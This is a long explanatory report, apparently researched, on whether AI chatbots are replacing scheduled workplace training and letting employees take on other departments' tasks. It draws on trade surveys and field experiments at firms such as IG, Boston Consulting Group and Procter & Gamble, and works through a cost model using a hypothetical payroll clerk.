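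Goel and colleagues say an AI tutor can also support learning on demand, but their experiment seems to have tested a set lesson on a skill the researchers chose. Hardman describes the coaching as part of people's normal work, though she admits she is partly guessing at the set-up. No published trial appears to have compared employees sent on a course with employees who learned the same workplace skill from an AI tool as their tasks required it, and then tested both groups without AI.

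A large trial now under way will not show whether AI tools teach better than a course, because its comparison group worked without the tools and took no course instead. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, are studying thousands of sales and support staff at a technology company, which randomly gave some of them AI tools that listen to calls and suggest what to say. The trial may show whether people improve over time with such tools, since later learning is one of its listed outcomes. The researchers registered their plan in May 2026, after the company had done some analysis of its own.

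The missing trial would be awkward to design. A firm could send a third of its payroll clerks on the two-day database course, give another third a chatbot and two days to use it, and leave the rest untrained as a comparison, since clerks pick up some skills anyway. A clerk with the chatbot may become excellent at overtime queries but learn nothing else about databases, because nothing else came up. She would do well on a test of overtime queries but badly on one covering the whole syllabus. The fairest test would probably be to have the clerks write, without AI, a sample of the queries they turn out to need over the next six months.

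## Is on-demand AI learning replacing scheduled corporate training?

Most firms seem to be keeping their scheduled courses and looking for cheaper ways to run them. In two of three recent trade surveys, employees spent at least as many hours in training as the year before, although spending per person fell by more than a quarter. German firms that adopted AI became slightly more likely to send staff on courses. None of these figures measures how much people learn by asking a chatbot, so on-demand AI learning may be growing quickly alongside the courses. No trial has shown whether a payroll clerk would learn more from a database course or from a chatbot, so her firm has to decide whether to pay for the course without that evidence.

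### The case for replacing courses

Corporate training analyst Josh Bersin popularised the phrase "learning in the flow of work" in 2018. The idea is that people should be able to learn when a task calls for it, without leaving work to attend a course. At the time, that mostly meant short videos and searchable guides, which might not cover the problem at hand. A chatbot suits the idea much better because a clerk can paste in her own query and ask why the query counts some overtime twice.

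Courses often come at the wrong time. A clerk who takes a database course in March and first needs to write a query in October will have forgotten much of it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning them a day later took about two-thirds of the original effort. People remember useful database commands better than nonsense syllables, but the clerk has gone seven months without practice rather than a day.

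Courses also go out of date. In *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten people who used Microsoft's Copilot at work. One found it hard to keep up even with the product's name changes. Sahni and Chilton doubt that formal training alone can cope with tools that change so fast, and they suggest putting tips and feedback inside the tool.

edX sells courses, but its *L&D trends 2026* (2026) accepts part of the complaint about scheduled training. It argues that what people learn doesn't reach their jobs and projects quickly enough. This diagnosis suits a course provider because it places the failure after the course. But a clerk who learns a command because she needs it that morning doesn't have this problem.

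### What courses provide besides answers

A chatbot is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask. A senior manager in consulting told Sahni and Chilton much the same about Copilot: "if I don't need anything, I don't know what else it can do." Suppose the clerk's overtime query also pulls up every employee's salary and home address, and she emails the spreadsheet to six managers. Because the query worked, she had no reason to ask about data protection. The chatbot might have warned her if she had mentioned where the spreadsheet was going. A database course for payroll staff would probably cover this early on, whether or not anyone asked.

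A course can also end with a certificate, which lets the clerk prove her skill to other employers. Her current employer benefits if she can't, so she and the firm may disagree about whether a chatbot can adequately replace the course.

Firms also need common standards. Forty clerks should treat overtime on a public holiday the same way, but they may get different answers if each asks a chatbot in her own words. Colleagues can also spread mistakes. One of Sahni and Chilton's interviewees knew people who barely used Copilot because they mistook a limit on the length of one conversation for a limit on their total use.

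Some training exists mainly because the law requires it. An employer may have to show that every warehouse worker has had forklift training, and a list of questions to a chatbot won't prove that. In a survey of 340 organisations by ATD (2026), an association for corporate trainers, 95% offered mandatory or compliance training, according to Dawson, in *Your Employees Are Learning. But Is It Working?*

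Finally, a scheduled course gives people time to learn and a reason to put off other work, such as answering email. The researcher Katherine Kellogg studied an organisation called LegalCo, which gave staff training and a safe place to experiment with AI, and encouraged them to build tools that others could use. MIT Sloan reports that staff gradually stopped taking part because the experiments created so much extra work.

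| What people or firms need | Scheduled training | On-demand AI learning |
|---|---|---|
| Help when a task calls for it | Only if the course falls in the right week | Within minutes |
| Current information | Only after somebody revises the course | Often, if the tool can read current documents |
| Advice on their own task | As far as the trainer's time allows | Yes, if they can describe the task |
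| Topics they didn't know existed | A good syllabus includes them | Only if the tool happens to raise them |
| A sensible order of topics | The trainer sets it | It depends on what work comes up |
| Common standards | Everyone hears the same rules | Answers vary with the question |
| Proof of skill or attendance | Certificates, exams and registers | Usually none |
| Time to learn | Usually protected | Only if the manager allows it |
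| Little time lost on unused material | Often poor | Good |

A firm could fill several of the gaps in the right-hand column by giving the chatbot its payroll rules and a list of topics to raise, and by making the clerk pass a test at the end. But that would be AI-supported training, and someone would still have to decide what clerks should know.

### When does a course save time?

Whether the clerk's course is worth her time depends on how much of it she uses and how well she learns without it. Every number in this example is invented. The course lasts two seven-hour days, or 840 minutes, and covers 40 techniques. In the simplest case, she remembers all of it and never needs help with those techniques again.

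Write *H* for the length of the course, *N* for the number of techniques, and *s* for the share of them she needs within a year. Without the course, she would ask a chatbot about each of those techniques *k* times, taking *m* minutes per question. With probability *p* she acts on a wrong answer, which takes *w* minutes to put right. The course saves time if

s·N·k·(m + p·w) > H.

Suppose a question takes 6 minutes, and 5% of questions lead to a mistake that takes two hours to fix. Each question takes 6 + 0.05 × 120 = 12 minutes on average, including the time spent fixing mistakes. If the clerk learns well from the chatbot and asks about each technique only twice, the course saves time only if she uses more than 87.5% of what it teaches within the year. If she pastes in the answers, learns nothing and has to ask about each technique ten times, the course saves time if she uses more than 17.5%.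 The case for the course is therefore weaker when people learn well from AI.

The course compares better when mistakes take longer to fix. If a wrong query causes everyone in the warehouse to be underpaid and takes 40 hours to sort out, each question takes up 126 minutes on average. The course then saves time if she uses just over 8% of it, even if she would have asked only two questions about each technique.

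Forgetting strengthens the case for the chatbot. If the clerk remembers only half of what she needs from the course, the course prevents only half as many questions, and all these thresholds double. The 87.5% threshold becomes 175%, so in that case the course can't save time even if she needs all of it.

A course could also help her catch the chatbot's mistakes. If it halves her chance of acting on a wrong answer, from 5% to 2.5%, it saves her an average of 3 minutes per question when mistakes take two hours to fix, and an hour per question when they take 40 hours. She would recover the 840 minutes the course takes after 280 questions in the first case and 14 in the second. A short course on how payroll queries go wrong might therefore be a better use of her time than a long one on how to write them.

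The calculation leaves out the course fee, as well as the certificate and everything else in the table that is hard to measure in minutes. It also covers only one year, so it undervalues skills that last longer.

### What happened to training after firms adopted AI

*Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Muehlemann, 2025) followed German firms from 2019 to 2023 through a yearly survey of about 3,000 workplaces. Over that period, the share using AI rose from 4% to 6.1% among firms with fewer than 250 employees, and from 10% to 24% among larger ones. Muehlemann compared firms that adopted AI in different years with firms that never used it during the period.

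Among firms that trained apprentices, those that adopted AI and kept using it took on about 14% more new apprentices afterwards. A German apprenticeship combines two to three and a half years of work with part-time vocational school, making it one of the most formal kinds of scheduled training. If AI had made such training redundant, these firms should have taken on fewer apprentices. The increase came in the year of adoption and was no longer statistically clear three years later. Adopting AI was not clearly linked to whether a firm trained apprentices at all.

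Muehlemann suggests that apprenticeships are a cheap way to build skills that complement AI. The state pays for the schooling, apprentices earn less than qualified staff, and employers may expect young people to adapt easily. Apprenticeship content can also change. In 2020, 40% of firms with AI had a process for deciding whether to add new material, compared with 17% of firms without it. This partly answers the complaint that courses go out of date quickly, at least for employers that update them.

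The survey also covered courses, seminars and workshops for existing staff that the employer supported with money or time off. Firms that adopted AI became about 4 percentage points more likely to offer such training, a small change given that around 60% of firms without AI already offered it. The share of employees who took part did not clearly rise.

The mix of people who got the training changed more. By the third year after adoption, the share of trainees in high-skilled jobs had risen by 9.5 percentage points. However, only firms that adopted AI in 2020 could have reached their third year by 2023, and the average rise across all years after adoption was 1.7 points, which could be chance. If the shift is real, people in simpler jobs are getting a smaller share of the courses, perhaps because their employers expect to automate some of their tasks.

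Muehlemann does not present any of these results as strictly causal, because a new chief executive might be keen on both AI and training. The main analysis also leaves out firms that gave up on AI, as nearly 10% of large firms did in 2023 alone. The result for existing staff is particularly shaky, because Muehlemann's earlier draft, with data only up to 2021, found that AI adoption reduced their training.

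Most of the AI in this survey was not generative. The questions gave pattern recognition as an example, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 took on about a third more apprentices, which Muehlemann thinks may reflect newer tools such as language models. But that estimate covers a single year and doesn't show whether firms elsewhere are hiring fewer beginners.

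*Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,406 firms in the European Union, Britain and the United States, some of which adopted at least one advanced digital technology, such as AI or robots, between 2018 and 2023. Compared with firms that adopted none, adopters' training spending per employee fell by 11.3% after two years and by 13.8%, or about €33 a year, after three. Both estimates are only weakly statistically significant. The decline came from a group of technologies that included AI, digital platforms and virtual reality, while robots, drones and 3D printers had no clear effect.

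Brunello and colleagues think that technology and training are *substitutes*, meaning that having more of one makes adding more of the other less valuable. In their data, technology and past training both raised a firm's output, but training raised it less in firms that had the technology. This fits Acemoglu and Pischke's account of why firms pay for training. If a chatbot already writes adequate queries, a database course adds less to a clerk's output, so the firm will stop paying for training sooner.

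Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less training. The researchers had no data on training hours, and online courses can cost less than in-person ones. They tried to rule out cheaper training as the whole explanation by looking at Italian firms in 2010, 2014 and 2017. Where spending per employee fell, the share of employees who received training usually fell too (the correlation was 0.64). But that check covered Italian firms in general, so it doesn't show what happened to hours in firms that had just adopted a new technology.

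These results conflict less with Muehlemann's than they first appear to. In both studies, adopters became more likely to provide some training. In Brunello and colleagues' data, the share of firms spending anything on training rose by roughly 7 percentage points within three years, from about 47%. Among firms that spent something, the amount per employee fell by 17.3%. Part of that fall may come from firms that had just started training and had small budgets. Muehlemann counted firms and people, while Brunello and colleagues measured spending, so both could be right if firms are offering cheaper courses to more people.

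### More hours for less money?

Recent trade surveys show a similar pattern. The largest, run by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, covered more than 4,600 organisations between November 2025 and January 2026, according to SHRM's *The Quiet Insourcing of Employee Development* (2026). Training magazine's *2025 Training Industry Report* (2025) covers American companies and educational institutions with at least 100 employees.

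| Survey | Training hours per employee per year | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| SHRM, 2025 to 2026 (median) | 8, unchanged | $414 to $299 |
| ATD, 2024 to 2025 (average) | 13.7 to 16.7 | $1,254 to $846 |
| Training magazine, 2024 to 2025 (average) | 47 to 40 | $774 to $874 |

The levels differ so widely that the surveys can't be measuring the same thing in similar firms. A few organisations that train heavily can pull up an average but hardly affect a median. Changes from year to year may also depend on who replied. ATD's averages would imply that the typical firm cut its spending by a third in 2025, which is hard to believe. Still, two of the three surveys show hours holding steady or rising while spending fell. In Hong Kong, training reached 19.4 hours per employee in 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Employee training hours in Hong Kong hit 14-year high amid AI push*).

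ATD's possible reasons for the lower spending include virtual classrooms that save on trainers' travel, smaller training departments and automated administration. SHRM suggests that firms may be using technology to make their own courses faster. The share of training budgets that went to outside providers fell from 25% to 15%. Multiplying median spending per employee by the median outside share suggests, as a rough estimate, that a typical firm's spending on outside training fell from about $104 per employee to $45. If AI helped cause that drop, it has so far done more to replace some of the people who write and sell courses than to replace the courses.

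The market for courses may be stronger than that suggests. Training magazine found that American spending on outside products and services rose by 29% in 2025, to $16 billion. Of the 164 training providers it surveyed, 42% reported higher revenue and 24% reported lower. The survey ended in July 2025, so providers' fortunes may have changed by the time SHRM collected its data. By November 2026, heads of learning expected bigger budgets, according to *TJ Newsflash 25 November* (Cook, 2026).

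AI still delivers very little organised training. In Training magazine's survey, 37% of organisations used it as a learning technology, up from 25% a year earlier, but it accounted for only 2% of training hours, up from 0.8%. That 2% probably doesn't include the clerk's questions to a chatbot, because nobody records them as training. It probably also excludes cases like the European call centre, where AI helped human trainers decide what to teach.

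Older training methods are still widely used. Dawson reports that the share of organisations using live classrooms rose from 61% to 83% in ATD's survey, though part of that increase probably reflects a change in who answered. Training Tracker's *2026 in Review* (2026) cites a newer industry survey in which 92% of organisations had a learning management system, the software that assigns courses and records who completed them. Dawson's organisation and Training Tracker both sell to training departments, so neither has much reason to report that courses are in decline.

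AI has also become a subject for courses. According to ATD's *2026 State of the Industry Report Indicates Latest TD Trends* (2026), 55% of surveyed organisations taught practical AI skills. In SHRM's survey, 32% offered AI training beyond what compliance required. Giving people an AI tool doesn't guarantee that they will use it, let alone learn from it, and on-demand AI learning can't replace courses for people who never use the tool. Deloitte reports that fewer than 60% of workers with access to AI use it in their daily work, and quotes the head of personnel at Walmart International as saying that employers need a change in behaviour.

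Only 16% of organisations in SHRM's survey measured the return on their training, so few employers could say whether replacing a course had worked. For the next five years, most of the organisations wanted to prioritise critical thinking, a skill people need to judge a chatbot's answers.

### Why people skip the training on offer

Nine of the ten people Sahni and Chilton interviewed thought formal training in Copilot would be useful, but seven had ignored the introductory videos. Six preferred to find things out for themselves, and five said they had no time. None relied mainly on formal training.

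Six of the ten learned mostly from colleagues, three learned by trying things out, and one left most Copilot tasks to two assistants, so they didn't rely mainly on AI to teach them, either. One man discovered a useful request because a colleague accidentally typed it into a meeting's chat. This way of learning left large gaps. Seven rated Copilot's effect on their efficiency at 6 or more out of 10, but only two rated their confidence in using all its features at 7 or more. Some gave up on a feature after about 15 minutes or a single failure.

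With only ten interviewees, these numbers are weak evidence about workers in general. The researchers found the participants through professional networks in late 2024, and all had at least 12 years' experience. Beginners might have welcomed the videos more. Workers who skip a video about Copilot might still take a course on databases or employment law.

Whether people take training also depends on their manager. Diaz, Neyra-Nazarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Training within Firms*, studied a car manufacturer in Argentina and a fast-food chain and a retailer in Colombia, using records from 2017 to 2020. Head office designed the courses, paid employees for time spent training, and told them that promotions and lateral moves required new skills. Yet only 17% of the car workers in an average team took any training in a year, compared with 26% of the retail staff and 80% of the restaurant staff.

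Managers did not teach these courses or earn anything extra when their staff took them, but their attitudes varied. Some explained how a course could help someone's career, while others thought it kept people from their work. All three firms regularly moved managers or workers between teams for reasons unrelated to training, so Diaz and colleagues could estimate how much each manager contributed to their staff's training. Within eight weeks of getting a manager above the firm's median on this measure, people started 45% more courses at the car manufacturer, 55% more at the restaurant chain and 60% more at the retailer. These figures include courses that people didn't finish.

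The restaurant chain and the retailer surveyed their managers. Those who encouraged training were more sociable, involved staff in decisions and paid more attention to weak performers. Across the firms, teams whose managers encouraged training had fewer absences and resignations and more promotions. The courses probably don't explain all of these differences, since managers who take an interest in their staff are likely to help them in other ways too.

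Managers don't always send the people who would benefit most to training. *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training* describes a trial in which middle managers recommended production supervisors for a soft-skills course, and the researchers randomly chose who attended from among those with similar recommendations. The course raised the productivity of the less recommended supervisors by 12% but had no effect on that of the most highly recommended. The researchers ruled out favouritism and poor information as explanations. Managers may have used the course to reward supervisors they wanted to keep, because they face a lot of extra work when one leaves.

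Employees don't need a manager's recommendation to ask a chatbot a question, so on-demand AI learning could help people whom managers overlook. But it is voluntary, and Diaz and colleagues cite research by Sandvik and co-authors that found voluntary training attracted the best employees, who benefited least from it. The clerk's manager can still influence whether she learns anything from the chatbot, by demanding the overtime table by noon or by giving her until Friday and asking her to explain how the query works.

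## Can AI let employees do another department's work?

Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, sorted more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users and found that about one in six concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's own. The report comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and benefits if firms believe it makes staff more versatile.

Chin and Richmond used the roles that users had stated when signing up for a business account to place them in eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. ChatGPT then matched each message to one activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Activities common to most occupations, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, counted as generic. Any other message counted as part of the user's own occupation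 if O*NET linked that occupation to the activity or to a very similar one. The remaining messages counted as task crossover.

Of all work messages, 61.5% were generic and 38.5% were specific to an occupation. Of the occupation-specific messages, 43.5% belonged to an occupation other than the user's, which is about 16.8% of all work messages (0.385 × 0.435, allowing for rounding). The 43.5% figure leaves out the generic messages, which are most of what people use ChatGPT for at work.

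Crossover made up 77% of occupation-specific messages from customer-experience staff, 75% from designers, 69% from human resources, 56% from legal staff and 53% from marketers. It was below half in the other three groups. Outsiders asked most about marketing and engineering. On average, engineering tasks accounted for 7.4% of messages from people in other occupations, compared with 1.7% for design tasks.

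Some of this apparent crossover is part of the employee's own job. More than a quarter of designers' occupation-specific messages resembled marketing tasks, but that category includes requests for flyers and campaign graphics, which designers have always made. Likewise, a support worker who troubleshoots a customer's software is doing her own job, even if the task is classified as engineering.

Message counts are also a poor measure of how people spend their time, because people ask more about what they don't know. Suppose the clerk spends 38 hours a week on payroll and 2 on a database query, but sends ChatGPT 8 messages about payroll and 12 about the query. Crossover then makes up 60% of her occupation-specific messages but 5% of her working week.

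The messages also don't show that AI changed anyone's job. As Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* points out, the analysis can't separate new work from duties people already had. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, concludes that early use of AI had no detectable effect on the mix of tasks people reported. Workers who used generative AI were more likely to report that their job had gained or lost tasks. But the link with lost tasks disappeared when the researchers compared people in the same occupation, and the link with new tasks became much weaker when they allowed for differences between countries.

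People may turn to AI when they have no specialist to ask. Among users who sent a moderate number of messages, crossover made up 18.9% of work messages in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts and 16.3% in those with more than 100. That fits the idea, but the difference is small, and the heaviest users showed no consistent pattern.

Asking ChatGPT to review a contract does not make a salesman competent in contract law. Chin and Richmond could not see whether people used the answers they got, how good those answers were, or whether a specialist checked them. To learn how well people can do another department's work, researchers have to assign them tasks from that department and grade the results.

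### Programmers and marketers write for the company website

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG, a British online trading firm. Of their 78 participants, 12 were web analysts, who regularly wrote investing articles for the company's website, according to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew what such articles were for but didn't normally write them. The other 40 were technologists, mostly software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

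Everyone first planned an article by choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers gave IG's own generative AI tool to randomly chosen people in each group. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5 using a scoring chart from the firm's head of research.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
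|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 or 3.38 |

With AI, both the marketers and the technologists made better plans than the analysts made without it. AI also brought the marketers' articles level with the analysts', but the technologists' articles still scored about half a point lower. Rand gives the technologists' writing score with AI as 3.42, while Harvard Business Review gives it as 3.38 and lists 3.42 as their score without AI. One account has probably swapped the two numbers, but either way AI hardly changed the quality of the technologists' articles.

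Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term *GenAI wall* for the point at which AI can no longer narrow the gap between outsiders and specialists. The technologists may still have benefited, because AI cut the average time for writing an article from 87 minutes to 22 across all participants. If they saved as much time as everyone else, they produced articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time, which might be enough for a firm that badly needs articles.

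The groups were very small, as the workplace publication Charter also warns. If half of each group had the tool, the comparison among AI users involved about six analysts, 13 marketers and 20 technologists. A study comparing six people with 13 can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The marketers' average was almost identical to the analysts', but a larger trial could easily find a real gap. The evidence that technologists lagged behind marketers is somewhat stronger, because those groups were larger and the gap was half a point. Neither Rand nor Harvard Business Review gives margins of error.

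### Did the technologists spoil good drafts?

The researchers interviewed participants to find out why the technologists had struggled. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that many of the technologists' edits made the AI's text worse. They removed phrases that sounded like marketing, cut articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted lines urging readers to take the next step. The same changes might improve a technical manual. One data scientist didn't understand the catchy openings that the tool suggested, so he "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

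Harvard Business Review gives a different explanation, which is that many technologists simply pasted in what the tool suggested. It matters which explanation is right. Write *D* for the score that the AI's draft would have earned unedited, and *e* for the net effect of a person's edits. The finished article then scores

*D* + *e*.

If marketers and technologists started from equally good drafts, the half-point gap between them came entirely from *e*. But we still don't know *D*, the quality of the raw draft. If the raw draft would have scored 3.9, the marketers' edits made no difference overall and the technologists' edits made it worse. The firm could fix that by telling technologists not to edit the draft. If the raw draft would have scored 3.4, the technologists added nothing and the marketers improved it by half a point, so the firm needs somebody who can edit.

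Bojinov told Charter that people outside their field are "performing at the baseline of the model", which suggests the second case, but the stories of harmful edits suggest the first. Scores for a few unedited drafts would have helped settle this, but Candelon and Bojinov report none.

The kind of help people get from AI may also matter. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which experts and non-experts wrote advertisements that then ran on social media. Non-experts who wrote their own text and got feedback from AI attracted about as many clicks as experts. Experts who started from an AI draft did worse than experts without AI, apparently because the draft drew them towards generic ideas. Clicks are a better test than an executive's opinion, at least for advertisements. The result suggests that outsiders like IG's technologists might do better if they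 wrote their own drafts and then asked AI for criticism, although IG's articles were longer and nobody has tried this there.

### Consultants do data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested a bigger jump, from consulting to data science, at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. They randomly gave consultants either GPT-4 with a short lesson on using it for technical problems, or a lesson on using Google and the websites that programmers consult. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. They had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, and 487 finished both. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

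The coding task was to clean and combine two sets of customer records in Python and find the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, consultants mostly looked for errors in an analysis and interpreted a model's output. In the prediction task, they built a model from past football results and judged how far an investor could rely on it. The researchers designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own.

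| Task | Points behind data scientists without AI | Points behind with GPT-4 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 63% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 40% |

These are large gains for people with less than half an hour of training. Consultants who could already code and had GPT-4 came within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, which is some evidence that having related skills helps.

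The coding score overstates how useful the consultants' work would be, however. It counts the share of ten steps that each person got right, but a manager who wants the names of five customers needs all ten to be right. Only five people with GPT-4 got everything right, out of 167 who submitted the task, and nobody without GPT-4 did. The data scientists might also have scored higher with GPT-4, so the trial doesn't show how far consultants would trail specialists who have the same tool.

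Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, including how to filter rows in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The consultants who had used GPT-4 did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, because it makes people more capable only while they are using it.

Five questions are a weak test of retained skill, and no one repeated a task without GPT-4. The comparison group also worked on data science, with web searches for help, so the result shows that GPT-4 users learned no more than that group, though they may still have learned something. But if they had gained anything close to the skill their coding scores implied, they should have done clearly better on these questions. A firm that moved one of them into a data-science job because of her coding scores would need to make sure she still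 had GPT-4.

Several of the researchers worked for Boston Consulting Group or OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to the former during the experiment.

At IG, AI helped outsiders more with planning than with writing. Candelon and Bojinov advise firms to use mixed teams for ideas and leave execution to people who know the field. The consultants' results don't fit that advice very well, because their biggest gain was in writing code, which is execution. They had also received clear rules for handling missing, junk and duplicate records, so an expert had already decided what clean data should look like. GPT-4 closed the smallest share of the gap on the prediction task, which left more decisions to the consultants.

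A better explanation for both experiments may be that AI helps outsiders most when someone can write down what a good result looks like. A plan for an IG article and a list of rules for cleaning data both follow a template, but much of what makes an article persuasive is harder to put into instructions. This explanation is tentative because the three data-science tasks also differed in how well GPT-4 could do them.

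### Research staff with commercial ideas

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 experiment at Procter & Gamble, where research and commercial staff were supposed to contribute different things to the same product. Employees from both departments spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They worked alone or in pairs with one person from each department, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.

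Among people who worked alone without AI, research staff mostly proposed technical solutions, and commercial staff mostly proposed ideas about the market. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix of technical and commercial ideas. Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated how technical each proposal was, and separately rated its quality. More technical proposals scored neither higher nor lower for quality, so the broader mix did not seem to lower quality.

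The assistant also helped people who seldom worked on new products. Those who worked alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar people who worked alone without it, and about as well as pairs that included someone who regularly worked on new products. Pairing two inexperienced people without AI produced no detectable improvement.

As in the Argentine experiment, participants' answers may have become more alike because they came from the same source. For many participants, AI wrote more than three-quarters of the final text. The experiment had no test without AI that could show whether researchers who submitted such text understood the commercial part or still knew nothing about marketing.

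AI also seemed to make people slightly worse at choosing between ideas. Everyone had to produce five ideas and pick one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI (guessing would give 20%). The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better on average, because all five of their ideas were better. At this early stage nobody had to make the product work, so the experiment doesn't show that a marketer with AI can do a chemist's job. Four of the authors work for Procter & Gamble.

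### What an outsider needs to know

Knowledge distance seems to matter mainly because it limits how well people can judge AI's output. IG's marketing specialists had no experience of writing the articles, but they could recognise a good one. The Procter & Gamble staff had worked at the company for about 11 years on average, so even those from the other department knew the products and customers. IG's technologists were highly skilled, but they had learned to judge writing from a different kind of document.

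The payroll clerk is in a better position than the technologists, even though she can't write code. She can compare the total in her overtime table with last quarter's payroll, and she will notice if the warehouse appears to have worked no overtime in December. An employee can therefore do work far outside her own field if she has an independent way to check the result.

Managers can't assume that using AI will teach staff when to distrust it. After the data-science tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On four problems that it couldn't solve, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses, people who had just used it were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident in it than people who hadn't. This resembles the case of the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer about which brand to back.

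If judgement is the main obstacle, firms could try to teach it directly. Olga Pirog, who formerly led data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that training should shift from teaching novices to write towards teaching them what makes writing good. IG's marketers had that knowledge without having written the articles, but they had gained it by working in marketing. Pirog herself says people can't develop taste or judgement without doing the work. Nobody has tested whether a short course would give a programmer enough judgement.

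### Would a newer model move the limit?

All three experiments date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. By 2025, OpenAI models' win rate in one test against professionals' work had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a single year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The models did best on well-defined projects for which all the necessary context fitted into the prompt, and an outsider may still not know what context to provide.

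A better model raises *D*, the quality of the unedited draft. Once the draft is nearly as good as an article can be, a marketing specialist can improve it very little. A technologist can then match her by leaving it unedited, but he will still fall behind if he keeps deleting whatever sounds like marketing. In data science, a current agent could probably complete the coding task from start to finish, so repeating that experiment today would mostly measure whether consultants interfered with the agent.

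Better models could even give the outsider an advantage on some tasks. Suppose an agent can write any query correctly once someone has explained what it should count. The analyst's skill at writing queries would then matter less, and the clerk would be better placed to do the task because the clerk knows, and the analyst doesn't, that the warehouse uses one overtime code incorrectly. Task crossover would then be most useful for the person who has the problem, and less useful for someone who merely has time to spare.

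People in non-technical jobs have started using more powerful tools. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that every department at the company, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses its agent Codex as its main AI tool. Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's AI use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). OpenAI's lawyers are not typical, because they can get help from the people who built the agent, and heavy use doesn't show that their work is good.

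One system administrator interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) described using AI to build dashboards in half a day that specialised business analysts would normally make. Another said that AI might complete 60% to 70% of a task, but that finishing it still took expertise. These are a few people's impressions, and they may reflect the tools their employers provide.

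To find out whether the limit has moved, researchers could repeat the IG experiment with a current model and grade some unedited AI drafts alongside the finished articles. They should randomly assign the technologists either to edit their drafts or to submit them unchanged. If the unedited drafts match the analysts' best work, the limit no longer applies to that task. If analysts using AI still produce better articles than the drafts, expertise still matters. The researchers should also plant a few serious errors in the drafts, since an outsider who does well on ordinary work may miss the most damaging mistakes.

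Such a trial would need many more people. Suppose the standard deviation of article scores is 0.7 points, which is only a guess. A rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the gap to be detected divided by the standard deviation. Detecting a gap of half a point would then take about 31 people in each group, and detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take nearly 200. IG had 12 analysts in total, so the trial would have to include several firms.

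Ordinary company records could show whether employees can keep doing another department's work outside an experiment. A firm that introduced an AI agent in a staggered rollout could record who completed each query, article or contract before and after, how often a specialist had to redo the work, and how long that took. If payroll clerks wrote twice as many queries but analysts spent one day a week fixing them, the clerks' ChatGPT messages would show a lot of task crossover even though the analysts saved very little time.

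## Are employees changing jobs inside the firm because of AI?

There is little evidence that firms are moving more people between internal jobs because of AI. Danish workers who use chatbots have changed occupation slightly more often than similar workers who don't. But internal hiring and promotion both fell in the first half of 2025, according to data from the software company Workday.

In *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI*, Harvard Business School economist Sadun divides workers' adjustment to AI into three steps: experimenting with the tool, switching to other tasks and changing occupation. She argues that each step places a burden on workers that managers can reduce. The payroll clerk experimented when she asked a chatbot for a query. She would switch tasks if writing queries became a regular part of her job, and change occupation if she became an analyst. Becoming an analyst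 could be a lateral move, a promotion or a move to another employer, and many statistics don't distinguish between them.

### Experimenting with the tool

Experimenting takes the clerk away from work her manager is waiting for, and it may lead nowhere. It can also be risky, because if she finds that a chatbot can reconcile payslips, she has shown the firm that it may need fewer payroll clerks. Sadun thinks experimenting has the greatest downsides for experts, because their time is worth more and they have more to lose if AI can do their work.

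Employers seem to make a large difference to whether workers use chatbots. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. Where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer only encouraged their use, which costs very little, 76% had used one. Where the employer also supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. These comparisons adjust for occupation, age and experience, but employers keen on AI may also attract workers who are keen on it.

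### Switching tasks

A worker who switches tasks loses some of the benefit of being good at the old ones. For example, a clerk who can spot a wrong tax code in seconds benefits less from that skill if she spends her mornings writing queries, which she still does slowly.

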